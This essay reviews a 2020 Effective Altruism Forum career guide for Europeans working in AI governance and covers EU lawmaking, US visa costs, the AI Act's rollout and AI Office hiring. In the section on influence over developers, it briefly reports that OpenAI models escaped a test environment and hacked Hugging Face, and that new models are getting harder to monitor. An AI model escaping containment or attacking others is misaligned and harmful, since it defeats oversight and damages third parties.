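# "AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans": the 2020 guide and the choices Europeans face now

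## What the guide is and which careers it describes

*AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans* is a career guide that an anonymous author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2020. It describes how citizens of European countries could work on AI governance. AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use AI, and the work of designing them. The Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it. Before the guide, most of the movement's advice on AI governance careers concerned the United States. The guide predates both the AI Act, the general law on AI that the European Union adopted in 2024, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models such as large language models.

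The account "careersthrowaway" posted "AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans" on 16 May 2020, according to the EA Forum's *European Union* topic page. The forum's *Career choice* page lists two more posts by the same account from July 2020, a long report on careers in German politics and a retrospective on a year of thinking about the author's own career. The guide came out of that career search, and when writing it the author had been considering AI governance careers for about a year, had attended one workshop on them and had talked to people who worked in the field.

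The author gave one reason for staying anonymous: outside the EA community, being seen as very strategic about your career can count against you. That is an ordinary worry, but it leaves readers unable to check the author's nationality, employer or experience, or to tell whether the people consulted worked in a ministry, in Brussels or at a think tank. The author also admitted that much of the analysis was still fairly superficial because the guide covered so many topics. It therefore makes sense to judge the guide claim by claim. Anyone can verify what it says about formal rules, such as the unanimity that EU foreign policy positions require. But the only support for a remark like the one that think tanks matter less in Europe than in America is the word of an unknown author, who called it a weak impression.

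### Who does what in EU lawmaking

For careers inside the EU institutions, the guide refers readers to an earlier Forum post, Lauro Langosco's *AI policy careers in the EU* (2019). Langosco compiled it from interviews and conversations with people in the EU institutions, national governments and related bodies, and had no personal experience of the field either.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, normally proposes EU laws. It employs roughly three quarters of all EU staff. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) the public elects, and the Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states sit. Both amend the text, and both must agree on it before it becomes law. Their negotiators settle differences in meetings with the Commission known as trilogues. National governments therefore help make EU law, and they then have to apply much of it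 at home. They also keep control of foreign policy, defence and their own AI strategies, while the EU alone controls trade and competition policy.

Staff well below the top do much of the detailed work in each institution. Langosco reported that just two or three fairly junior officers may draft a Commission proposal, with the broad political aims coming from above. In the Council, civil servants from the national ministries hold most of the technical discussions and draft most of the amendments in working groups. Two committees, Coreper I and Coreper II, use that work to prepare the ministers' meetings. In the Parliament, the MEPs' policy advisers, mostly lawyers and economists, write amendments and do much of the preparation for the trilogues. One commenter under the post thought Langosco had missed an important layer, the cabinets of personal advisers around each Commissioner. The commenter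 argued that the permanent staff have much less freedom on a subject if a Commissioner's adviser takes it up as a personal cause.

The Parliament and the Council are formally equal, but many of Langosco's contacts considered the Council stronger, either because national interests constrain MEPs or because the Parliament is too divided to present a common position. Some disagreed. The Court of Justice later interprets the law in particular cases, setting precedents for how others must read it.

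The AI Act has added bodies that neither post could describe. The AI Office enforces the rules for frontier AI companies and plays a large part in writing them, according to *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, another Forum post. *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb ’24)* (2024), by the Forum user JOMG_Monnet, outlines the bodies around the Office. A scientific panel of independent experts advises it on general-purpose models, for instance on how to evaluate their capabilities. An AI Board of member-state representatives coordinates between countries and advises the Commission, so national governments have a say in how the EU implements the law as well as in passing it.

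### Research and industry

"AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans" sorts careers into four groups with blurred borders: research, industry governance, policy, and support and field-building. Industry governance contains two routes, policy contains four, and the other groups contain one each, making eight in all. The guide leaves out elected office because it would be the best choice for very few readers and is not mainly about AI governance. It also leaves out policy careers in China, since few Europeans could pursue one, but describes expertise on China as helpful in several of the other routes.

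The guide gives research little space because EA writers had already covered it widely. It recommended research because people still knew very little about AI governance, and somebody had to answer basic questions before policy jobs could do much good. Nationality hardly matters in research, because the community is global and credentials and contacts carry over between countries. The author thought a doctorate in a relevant field would probably help, though some research organisations close to EA cared less about credentials. The author also believed that people could move from research into the other routes more easily than in the other direction, and had heard that returning to academia after a long absence is often difficult.

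The first industry route is policy work at AI companies and industry bodies. The guide singled out OpenAI, DeepMind and the Partnership on AI, where companies and other groups work together on AI practice. The public affairs departments of large technology firms such as Microsoft and Facebook seemed somewhat less promising to the author, who held no strong view and hoped that more people would try them. Jobs on all these teams were already very competitive and often required technical understanding and good communication skills, ideally with policy experience as well. European citizenship was no formal bar, and the big firms had European offices, but getting a job in the United States could depend on whether the company thought a candidate was worth the trouble of immigration.

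The argument for this route was that leading companies would probably help to decide how societies govern AI, and that how they govern themselves might also matter a great deal. The author found the first claim plausible but had not thought about it much. A few months earlier, Langosco had raised a doubt about corporate lobbying, arguing that an employee can seldom change the position the company wants represented, whereas even a junior official can shape a law while drafting it. One of Langosco's contacts estimated that it takes eight to ten years in a company's government affairs department to gain real leeway over the company's position. Neither author documented a case of a policy employee changing what a company did, so both were guessing at the value of this route.

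Technical standards are the second industry route. A standard is an agreed specification, for example of how to test a product. Committees negotiate standards in national standards bodies, in international ones such as ISO and IEEE, and in the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. The author wrote "I don't know this path well at all", and did not know whether these organisations rely mainly on permanent staff or on experts lent by companies, or how careers in them progress. The guide does not mention whether nationality counts, and it refers readers to a separate report on international AI standards for the reasons why standards might matter.

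### The four policy routes

Nationality matters most for the first policy route, national security policy in the United States. The guide rates this route above the European policy routes, but a European needs a work visa to pursue it and later needs citizenship for relevant government posts, many of which also require a security clearance. Without citizenship, a person can work only outside government, for instance in a think tank. This is a real handicap because, as the author understood it, people in the American system often move in and out of government. The guide has almost nothing on what the work involves because it refers readers to an existing American guide. The author had not thought much about American commercial regulation or science policy, and had the impression that security concerns largely drove both.

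The guide covers European foreign and security policy more fully than any other route in Europe. The author argued that national governments, not EU or NATO staff, make the decisions in this field. Using two rankings of national power, the author judged Germany, the UK and France the most influential, followed at some distance by Italy, Spain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. The guide's advice was almost always to enter only the foreign policy of one's own country; a Dane, for example, should generally not try to join Germany's. The author gave Germany as an example of a country where a civil service career is meant to last for life and few people switch between the ministries, party politics and think tanks. Anyone in such a system needs to find out early whether the work suits them.

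The author expected European states to influence international norms on AI, above all in military matters, and thought that early arrangements could shape what is possible later, when AI becomes powerful enough to transform society. The guide names several openings:

- international rules on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision
- a common Western or NATO doctrine on AI in international security
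- global bodies such as the OECD's AI observatory
- a joint research effort modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory
- mediation between the United States and China

The author conceded that Europe would probably matter less than either of those two powers. NATO seemed more important than the EU for a shared military doctrine, because European states coordinate their defence with Washington through it. Langosco's interviews give some reason for caution about the whole route. Several interviewees said that foreign policy strategy is hard to influence because established schools of thought dominate it, and Langosco tentatively predicted that foreign ministries would do little to frame AI regulation and would matter mostly in acute crises. But Langosco saw room to shape questions on which no practice had yet formed, and thought any change that got through would probably last.

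The guide advises even readers who want to end up at NATO or in the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, to start in national government or a national think tank. It gives three reasons. First, people who start at home can delay choosing an international organisation while they build career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that make later jobs reachable. Second, national governments make the decisions in most of these organisations. EU foreign policy positions need unanimity among the member states, NATO's highest council consists of their representatives, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls is an agreement between governments. International staff can influence agendas and planning, but they do not make the final decisions. Third, people often find it easier to move from the national level to the international level than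 to move back. Governments can second officials to the EU's diplomatic service, where these officials usually rise faster, and they fill its top posts and most of NATO's top civilian posts with people from national careers.

The point about movement matters most for someone still undecided, because it means that starting at the national level closes fewer doors. The evidence for it is modest. The author knew of no secondments from the EU's diplomatic service back to national ministries, which is weaker than knowing that none exist. Langosco had reported the same one-way pattern for the EU institutions in general in an earlier post and leaned, with considerable uncertainty, towards starting in national government. But the guide cites that post, so the two sources are not independent. The author also acknowledged having no expertise in building a national foreign policy career, no idea how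 best to enter NATO's science and technology office, and no knowledge at all of the relevant United Nations bodies or how they recruit.

The guide covers EU commercial regulation, the third policy route, only briefly, though its title may lead many readers to expect this topic. The author described the work in four sentences, gave the reason for it in one, and returned to it only when ranking the routes. The author wrote that the EU, not the member states, would decide how to regulate AI, so going straight into the institutions and organisations around Brussels seemed best. Starting at the national level might work equally well, especially in Germany or France, and a person's existing contacts could decide the choice. This advice is less firm than the advice on NATO and diplomacy, but it follows from the same reasoning, because the EU does hold the power in this area. The passage does not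 address whether nationality matters.

The reason given was the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU because firms apply them worldwide or other governments copy them. Langosco had cited the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as an example. Langosco had also called a career in the EU institutions a bet that problems with AI can be solved through commercial regulation, trade and perhaps research funding. The case for this route is much weaker for readers who doubt that such tools can address the most serious risks, and the guide does not discuss that doubt.

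The last policy route is science and technology policy in the United Kingdom, which had left the EU a few months earlier. The author chose it because the UK had the strongest AI industry in Europe, including DeepMind, so an official there might have some influence over a leading laboratory. British rules might also have influence abroad, though less than American or EU ones. Other Europeans can join much of the British civil service, but the intelligence services, the diplomatic service and some other posts are reserved for UK nationals. The author estimated that naturalisation takes about six years and added that most people willing to change citizenship for their career should probably aim for US citizenship. The guide doesn't include technology policy in other European countries because the author thought that they had no cutting-edge laboratories to influence and that the EU dominated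 their regulation.

### Support and field-building

The last path, field-building, is described by the author as more a collection of jobs than a clear path. Some are support roles in AI governance organisations, such as managing research projects or running operations. Others are AI governance roles inside EA organisations. The guide's examples were research and grantmaking at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder; project management at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance; and some jobs at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. The author argued that a person who brings several capable people into a small field, or makes those already in it more effective, may achieve more than by doing the research or policy work alone, and thought field-building was probably the most valuable work at the time. Nationality does not matter for these jobs, and skills and connections count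 for more than credentials. However, the jobs have no standard career ladder, and how much the experience helps somebody move elsewhere depends on the job.

### Reception

The guide received 83 points from 43 votes, according to the EA Forum's career page. The same author's much longer July report on Germany received 121 points. The guide's only comment came from someone living outside Europe, who thanked the author for looking beyond America. Nobody with experience of a ministry, a standards body or the Commission publicly corrected the guide, although the author had asked experts on national foreign policy careers to write up their own advice.

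Seven later posts and two comments link to the guide, the earliest from 20 May 2020 and the latest from October 2025. Most of the posts are round-ups or collections. *Collection of work on 'Should you focus on the EU'* (MichaelA, 2022) includes the guide among fourteen items on whether people worried about AI's long-term risks should work on EU policy. MichaelA described the collection as quickly made.

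The guide's most visible placement was on a careers page for newcomers. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Career Resources*, published on 27 November 2022, listed two pieces of advice on European AI policy, the Langosco post and the guide, and one opportunity, a fellowship in EU technology policy. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has the same list on its blog. The compilers noted that the guide is broader than European policy, since it also covers work through organisations outside Europe, and warned that "we do not yet have expertise on European policy careers". In an undated version of *Career Resources*, a single compiler admits to knowing very little about the subject. The listing is therefore better evidence of how little advice for Europeans was available in 2022 than of any expert's approval.

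## How the guide chooses between Washington and Brussels, and how its forecasts held up

"AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans" recommends weighing three factors when choosing among the eight routes. The first is the expected impact of an average career on a route, leaving the reader's own circumstances aside. This depends on how much the jobs can achieve, how hard it is to advance in them and how few people already do the work. The second is personal fit, which 80,000 Hours roughly defines as a person's chances of excelling in a job. The third is the person's starting point, or how their existing career capital compares with what the route demands. Flexibility, the ease of changing route later, can also affect the choice.

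The author thought credentials count for more in continental Europe than in Britain or America. Continental think tanks seemed to want at least a graduate degree and often a doctorate, and some German civil service careers require a relevant graduate degree. Contacts matter less for entering the civil service because admission is standardised. Contacts also lose much of their value when a person moves, for example from Berlin to Washington, so a choice between capitals is hard to undo. Someone who is unsure can postpone that choice by starting in research, which keeps the other routes open.

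The author compared the average impact of only a few paths. Field-building ranked first, with two founders as examples: Allan Dafoe of GovAI and Jason Matheny of CSET, a Washington research centre on technology and security. The author ranked US national security policy above European foreign policy and British technology policy. The author also ranked it above EU regulation, but held this view "more weakly". The ranking does not include research, company jobs or standards work.

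### The argument for Washington

The main argument for Washington was that the United States has much more influence in the world than any European country and that its AI developers were further ahead. The author also thought people from the EA community could achieve more in Washington, because careers seemed to advance more easily there and government and think tanks offered more jobs.

Europe was more neglected, and American influence is harder to use because more people fight over policy in Washington. The author still judged the United States ahead, but said the balance might flip if, within a few years, hundreds of EA members were working on American AI policy and very few on European policy. The author could think of little else that would change the ranking of the United States above European foreign policy and British technology policy, but did not know which choice was better for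 someone able to build up the field on a large scale in a neglected country.

The comparison with EU regulation was closer. Regulatory work seemed less hierarchical and less contested than national security work, so a newcomer could arguably reach a useful post more easily. But there were probably far fewer such posts, and the author doubted that the EU had much influence over leading developers. The author also expected the EU's chance to write AI law to pass quickly, while AI would stay on the American security agenda for a long time.

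The premise about careers is the weakest one for the guide's intended readers. Americans may well advance easily in Washington, but a European cannot take most of the relevant government jobs for years. On the condition about numbers, the Forum post *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* (2022) estimated the EA community's whole effort on EU AI governance at about five full-time people, so Europe was still very neglected almost two years after the guide. It is unclear whether hundreds were working on American policy by then.

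### What the American route costs a European

The author called initial immigration the biggest obstacle. A European needs an employer willing to sponsor an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers, or a green card, which gives permanent residence. Both involve a lot of paperwork and legal fees. Citizenship follows in roughly 6 to 10 years, or sooner for someone who marries an American. The author also listed things that could hinder a security clearance, such as contacts in Russia or China, drug use, debts, dual citizenship and past work for another government. A few years in a European ministry could therefore complicate a later move to Washington. The author thought British nationals had the best prospects, because the UK belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and citizens of other Western European allies the next best.

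Sponsorship has become harder since 2020. The United States issues 65,000 H-1B visas a year and another 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). A lottery decides who can apply, and since early 2026 it has given candidates at the highest of four wage levels four entries and those at the lowest level one, according to the law firm Fragomen. Fredrikson, another law firm, expects companies to become much less likely to hire foreign students when they graduate from American universities. The guide had suggested getting an American science or engineering degree to make immigration easier.

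The $100,000 fee that President Trump imposed on many new H-1B petitions in September 2025 is in dispute. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck it down on 8 June 2026 as a tax that Congress had not authorised, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg wrote that the ruling freed employers nationwide from paying. On 24 July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). The administration renewed the fee in September (Anderson 2026, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*), but by 1 October a second federal judge had blocked it over the way agencies had made the rules (Ramesh 2026, *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*). Employers still cannot be sure that the fee is gone for good, because one district court has upheld it, and the law firm Littler noted over the summer that an appeal in that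 case was pending.

In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security also proposed a fee on a different legal basis. Its *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit. The department calculated this by dividing about $8.8 billion of immigration costs by 85,000 visas. CDF Labor Law (2026) pointed out that the proposed fee, unlike the earlier payment, would apply to foreigners already in the United States who switch to an H-1B.

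The proposed fee would not apply to petitions outside the annual limit. Universities and nonprofit research organisations can file such petitions, and they are natural employers for a European who cannot yet work in government. An offer from a university research centre is therefore worth much more to a European than a similar offer from a technology company, which would have to enter the lottery and perhaps pay a six-figure fee.

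A Danish student who graduated in 2020 and followed the guide's advice to go to Washington would become a citizen between 2026 and 2030 if she found a sponsor at once. She could not apply for most of the government posts the author had in mind until then. The EU negotiated the AI Act between 2021 and 2024, and she would have spent those years in American think tanks, universities or companies. A classmate who went to Brussels needed no visa and could have applied immediately for jobs with the people drafting and amending the law. The classmate might not have got one, and a researcher in Washington can influence policy without working for the government. But the delay affects almost every European who takes the American route, so it belongs in the estimate of that route's average impact. The author called the restriction to jobs outside government a significant disadvantage but left it out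 when comparing the routes' average impact.

### The closing window

The author expected the EU to pass a law on AI soon, and thought that later decisions would probably matter less and that the next major law would probably come 10 to 20 years afterwards. The only evidence was a comparison with data protection, where the GDPR came about 20 years after the directive it replaced.

The chance to influence the EU's AI rules lasted much longer than the author expected. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, eleven months after the guide appeared. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. The rules on general-purpose models, which matter most to people worried about advanced AI, were not in the original proposal. According to *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?*, general-purpose AI first appeared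 in a Council compromise text around the end of 2021. ChatGPT came out a year later, during the negotiations. Someone who started working in Brussels in the summer of 2020 had well over a year to prepare for the debate on general-purpose AI.

The Act then took effect in stages. The first eight bans, on practices such as social scoring, applied from February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Obligations for providers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Most of the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to apply from the same day, but a 2026 amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. For instance, some organisations that use high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 before they must assess the effects on fundamental rights, according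 to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Omnibus also added a ninth ban, from December 2026, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

On a strict reading, the Omnibus is not a major law, because it kept the Act's basic design of four risk levels, and nobody can test the forecast of 10 to 20 years before the mid-2030s. But the forecast mattered to the guide because it implied that officials who arrived after the first law would have little of importance left to decide. That implication was wrong. Within about two years of the Act's entry into force, the EU delayed a central part of it by sixteen months and banned a new class of products. The people who worked on those changes had as much to decide as many of those who negotiated the original text. More such work is under way. Some MEPs want to add rules on liability for harm caused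 by AI, and the Commission is taking comments until January 2027 on the form that organisations will have to use for their rights assessments.

### Influence over the leading developers

In 2020 it was unclear how much influence the EU would have over companies like OpenAI. "AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans" said it would be surprising if a foreign government had more influence over them than their own. Companies' responses to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which describes one way of complying with the AI Act, now provide some evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must meet the same legal obligations in some other way.

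The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes a change from the cooperative supervision of the preparatory period. The Office now expected companies to have their documentation ready, and it put extra questions to providers of models that the Act classifies as posing systemic risk. In the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

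These steps show that the EU can make American developers explain themselves, but it is much less certain that it can make them build or release models differently. In an open letter, a group of European organisations and two MEPs urged EU leaders to go beyond asking questions and, where necessary, use the Act's stronger measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves, and called on the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

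Reporting from September gives further grounds for doubt. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that worries about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. It also reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the AI Office could act. Axel Voss, a German MEP from the same party family as the Commission's president, said that enforcement was not at the level he would like. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the newsletter, has policy staff in Brussels, but the criticism here comes from the newspaper and Voss.

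The author's doubt has therefore held up better than the forecast about the window. Brussels has more legal power over the leading developers than it had in 2020, but has only just begun to use it.

### Whether the Brussels effect extends to AI

EU rules could matter more than the enforcement record suggests if companies and governments elsewhere adopt them anyway. MathiasKB (2022), in *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories*, argued that this depends on how AI develops. Drawing on the work of the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who named the Brussels effect, MathiasKB listed five conditions for companies to apply EU rules worldwide:

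- the EU wants to regulate
- its market is too large for companies to give up
- it has the capacity and the mandate to regulate
- the people and companies affected cannot easily move away from the rules
- making a separate version of the product for Europe costs too much

If AI improves gradually and companies sell each new version, all five conditions hold. MathiasKB contrasted this with a fast take-off, in which a few companies and governments race for a sudden breakthrough and the winner takes most of the gains. Three conditions then fail, because a developer would give up European sales to win the race, member states would use the Council to block rules that conflict with their national interests, and developers slowed by EU law would move elsewhere or lose to rivals that had already moved.

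The situation in 2026 has features of both scenarios. Private companies still lead development and want European customers. But the New York Times reported that the Commission had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, partly because of the economic and geopolitical drawbacks if other countries did not follow. The exemption for testing adds a problem that the five conditions don't cover. The EU's leverage comes from access to its market, so it has the least influence over a model that a company is still testing or using internally.

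EU law can also influence policy abroad in other ways. In *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes*, MichaelA noted that lawmakers elsewhere may copy an EU text to save themselves work, that EU policy can change what people consider normal, and that other countries can learn from the EU's mistakes. Even so, MichaelA thought the EU was probably already getting enough attention.

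Later writing is more sceptical of the Brussels effect. Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), argued that it is weaker for AI than it was for data protection. The United States and China now compete through subsidies and export controls, many countries want their own language models, and critics in France and Germany consider the AI Act too heavy a burden on small companies. Mok still saw the size and openness of the European market as an advantage. The essay gives reasons why the effect might be weakening, but it does not measure any decline, because it does not count the companies or governments that have followed the Act.

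### The case that Washington still matters more

Much of the case for Washington does not depend on forecasts. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so the US government has powers over them that do not depend on their sales in Europe. *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* collected further arguments without weighing them. Only 10 of 74 known projects to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do intellectually) were in the EU, and those were far from the best funded. If the decisive work takes place in military or intelligence research, the EU has little say, because it has no equivalent of the American defence research agencies. EU rules might also slow American developers more than Chinese ones, since the Americans earn more in Europe. The post's author personally believed that the EU did matter.

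In the comments, one reader argued that governing AGI would require quick and decisive action, which an American president can take and the EU cannot. The author largely accepted this for emergencies that leave three to six months to respond, but preferred the EU for anything slower, because Congress had been deadlocked for years while the EU kept passing technology laws. Both the reader and the author have been right so far. The EU has a binding AI law, and Mok wrote in 2025 that the United States still had none at federal level. But the Commission was still collecting information about incidents four months after the Hugging Face hack.

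International rules also depend heavily on Washington. The EU supports a proposal by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, while President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a hoax. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement in November 2026, encouraged partly by Trump's party losing both chambers of Congress.

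None of this shows where a particular European should work. In *How Europe might matter for AI governance* (2019), which appeared before the guide, Torges separated that question from the general case for working on European governance. He found most of the general reasons fairly weak and thought the best case rested on personal fit and comparative advantage, since many American government jobs are closed to foreigners. When a commenter suggested Europe's enthusiasm for regulation as a further reason, Torges asked whether it made Europe more important than the United States or China, and the commenter said no. Torges also argued that each extra person might achieve less in those two countries as more people went there, but the commenter doubted that this happens quickly. Changes to the H-1B visa since 2025 have strengthened his argument from personal fit, because a European may now struggle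 to get American jobs outside government too.

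## Getting a job in the EU institutions after the AI Act

EU citizens need no visa or sponsor to work in Brussels, but the EU institutions hire slowly and through unusual procedures. *AI policy careers in the EU*, Langosco's 2019 post, described four main ways in: a traineeship, an entry-level post as a permanent official, a job in an MEP's office, and a national civil service career that leads to the Council. All four still exist, and the AI Office has since added a fifth, with jobs that deal only with AI and are open to technical people.

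### The routes that Langosco described

The usual first step is a traineeship of about five months. The Commission runs the Blue Book traineeship and the Parliament the Schuman traineeship, and the Council and the Court of Justice have their own. According to Langosco, traineeships have a good reputation and help people get EU jobs or positions in think tanks and corporate public affairs departments. Applicants can often also apply directly to an MEP's office for an internship, which gives them more control over the subject. Some of these interns mostly handle logistics while others do research or write amendments, so it helps to ask beforehand what the work involves.

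After a traineeship, many people apply for a post at AD 5, the graduate entry grade on a scale that runs to AD 16. Langosco's contacts warned that promotion in the Commission is slow and that staff have little say in which posts they move to, so someone who hopes to work on AI could spend years on fisheries. One contact estimated that becoming the top adviser on a subject such as robotics and AI would probably take less than 20 years. Langosco argued that Commission jobs are for life, so there is enough time, but this offers little reassurance to anyone who expects the important decisions on AI to be made within a few years. A Commission employee was more optimistic, telling Langosco that what a person can influence depends more on connections and reputation than on their exact post.

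An MEP's office offers relevant work much sooner. MEPs hire many of their policy advisers within four years of graduation, but Langosco saw few chances to rise in the Parliament after that. A commenter, MathiasKirkBonde, replied that advisers commonly run for election themselves and that Langosco had dismissed elected office too quickly. The commenter argued that MEPs tend to follow whichever colleague knows most about an uncontroversial subject, so the first to become known for expertise in AI safety could have great influence. Langosco agreed that becoming an MEP looked very valuable. The argument is weaker now than in 2019 because AI has become one of the more contested subjects in Brussels, and an expert MEP would also need allies.

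Another commenter, Nico, suggested joining a Commissioner's cabinet. Nico had heard that the GDPR was mostly the idea of one adviser to the Commission's president, and pointed out that cabinet members influence both the first draft of a law and the negotiations on it. Neither Nico nor Langosco explained how to get such a job. Cabinets change with the Commissioners, so timing matters. *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb ’24)* advised readers to position themselves before the new Commission took office in 2024, and the next full change should follow the European elections in 2029.

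The Council's working groups recruit from national ministries, so the route to them begins with a ministry job in one's own country. Langosco didn't know the best path and suspected that it differs between countries. The February 2024 post recommended national administrations as a long-term career because governments such as France's had pushed back against the rules on general-purpose models at the end of the AI Act negotiations.

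### The 2026 competition for permanent posts

EPSO, the office that selects staff for the EU institutions, held a generalist AD 5 competition in 2019, with 22,644 candidates, and did not hold another until 2026, according to Euronews (2026). A graduate who read the guide in May 2020 therefore had to wait almost six years to apply through this route.

EPSO's AD5 competition for graduate administrators required a university degree of at least three years but no work experience (*AD5 graduate administrator competition is published now*, 2026). Euronews expected 50,000 to 60,000 applicants for 1,490 places, a success rate of about 3%. The final count was 174,727, or 117 applicants for every place (EPSO, *AD5 Graduates*, 2026). A well-prepared candidate has better odds than that if many applicants drop out, but the odds are still poor. Successful candidates aren't guaranteed a job, as they go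 on a reserve list from which the institutions can recruit.

Candidates take the tests remotely and can choose any of the 24 official EU languages. EU Training's *EPSO news* (2026) reported that EPSO split the tests into two stages because so many people applied. The verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning tests came first, from 9 to 13 November 2026, with the other tests to follow. People who applied by the March deadline will therefore almost certainly wait until 2027 for a result.

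Italy supplied 79,343 of the applicants, or 45%. Germany, which has more inhabitants, supplied 11,699, the Netherlands 2,729 and Denmark 987. Euronews' *Why are Northern Europeans snubbing EPSO and the EU institutions?* (2026) points to stronger labour markets in northern countries. The Commission has found that 15 of the 27 nationalities are underrepresented, and a 2025 decision allows it to take corrective measures after an assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Italy Supplies 45.4% of Applicants to EU Graduate Competition* (2026). Candidates from those 15 countries may therefore have an advantage once they are on the list. For everyone else, an AD 5 competition is worth entering when one opens, but it is a poor basis for a career plan.

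### What the AI Office added

When Langosco looked through the Commission's departments in 2019, only one unit stood out for AI, "Robotics and AI" in DG CONNECT, the department for digital policy. According to the Commission's *European AI Office* page, the AI Office, which is in the same department, now has six units and two senior advisers. The units for regulation and compliance and for AI safety do most of the enforcement of the AI Act. The other four cover research and robotics, innovation and policy coordination, AI for societal good, and health and life sciences. For people who want to work on the risks of advanced AI, the choice of unit therefore matters as well as the choice of employer.

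The anonymous February 2024 post called the Office "overall the largest opportunity for impact" in EU AI policy. Its author reported that the Office wanted to hire 100 people, about 80 of them from outside DG CONNECT, and advised readers to join immediately because early decisions would probably shape what came later. According to the post, useful experience included working at a technology company, a think tank or the Commission, and publishing articles on general-purpose AI. The author had seen interested people write directly to heads of unit.

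The Office had grown to more than 125 people by the autumn of 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. But this total includes staff from DG CONNECT units that became part of the Office, so it does not show how many jobs went to outsiders. The best evidence that the Office hired outsiders is its technical recruitment. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for it in two rounds in 2024, and the safety unit attracted a researcher from Oxford and RAND, a Google employee and someone from the UK's AI Security Institute. Langosco had described jobs for policy officers, lawyers and economists, with no obvious place for a machine learning engineer.

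### How the 2026 call worked

In July 2026 the AI Office invited people to apply for about 40 jobs that it expected to fill during 2027, all of them in the two enforcement units. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists four profiles:

- technology specialists, who test models, investigate possible breaches of the Act and follow new risks
- legal officers, who work on investigations and contribute to guidelines, codes of practice and secondary legislation
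- operations specialists, who keep track of contacts with the companies under supervision and organise the teams' work
- paralegals, who do legal research and manage case files

The technology profile covers people who train or test models or study interpretability, but also social scientists who run surveys, forecasters, auditors, project managers and experts on the supply of AI chips. The call doesn't specify a particular degree for it. Legal officers need a master's degree in law and two years of relevant experience, or a bachelor's degree and three years. This is slightly less strict than the February 2024 post, which listed a master's degree as a requirement. Paralegals need a post-secondary diploma and two years of experience.

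The successful candidates become contract agents, EU employees on fixed-term contracts. An applicant had to go through these steps:

1. Check the formal conditions. The main ones are citizenship of an EU country, a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second.
2. Register in the database of CAST, the EU's standing selection procedure for contract agents, by applying for at least one profile in the right function group. That is group III for paralegals and group IV for the other three jobs. Registration is always open.
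3. Fill in the AI Office's own form by midday on 8 September 2026 and choose one of the four profiles. Both steps are necessary, because the form tells the Office who is interested but the Office selects only people who are in the database.
4. Wait for a vacancy. The Office then searches the forms and may invite the best matches to the CAST tests, which are multiple-choice tests on a computer, to an interview, or to both.
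5. Pass the CAST tests, if the applicant has not done so already. Even then the Commission has no obligation to offer a job.

The citizenship rule excludes many people the guide was written for. British, Swiss and Norwegian citizens, for example, cannot take these jobs unless they also have EU citizenship.

The roughly 40 jobs also depend on the EU's budgets. The European Parliament gave final approval to the 2027 budget in late November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026). But the call also ties recruitment to the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission kept the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment. Resigning from another job before signing a contract is therefore risky. People who missed the September deadline can still register in CAST and fill in the general expression-of-interest form that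 the AI Office mentions on its website.

The contract runs for one year, and the Commission can extend it to six years in total. A contract agent in the AI Office works on AI from the first day but has to leave when the contract ends, unless another post comes up. The officials Langosco described have a job for life but may have to spend years on other subjects. The AD 5 competitions are an unreliable way for a contract agent to stay, because the last two generalist ones were seven years apart. Somebody who starts just after one competition could reach the end of the contract before the next.

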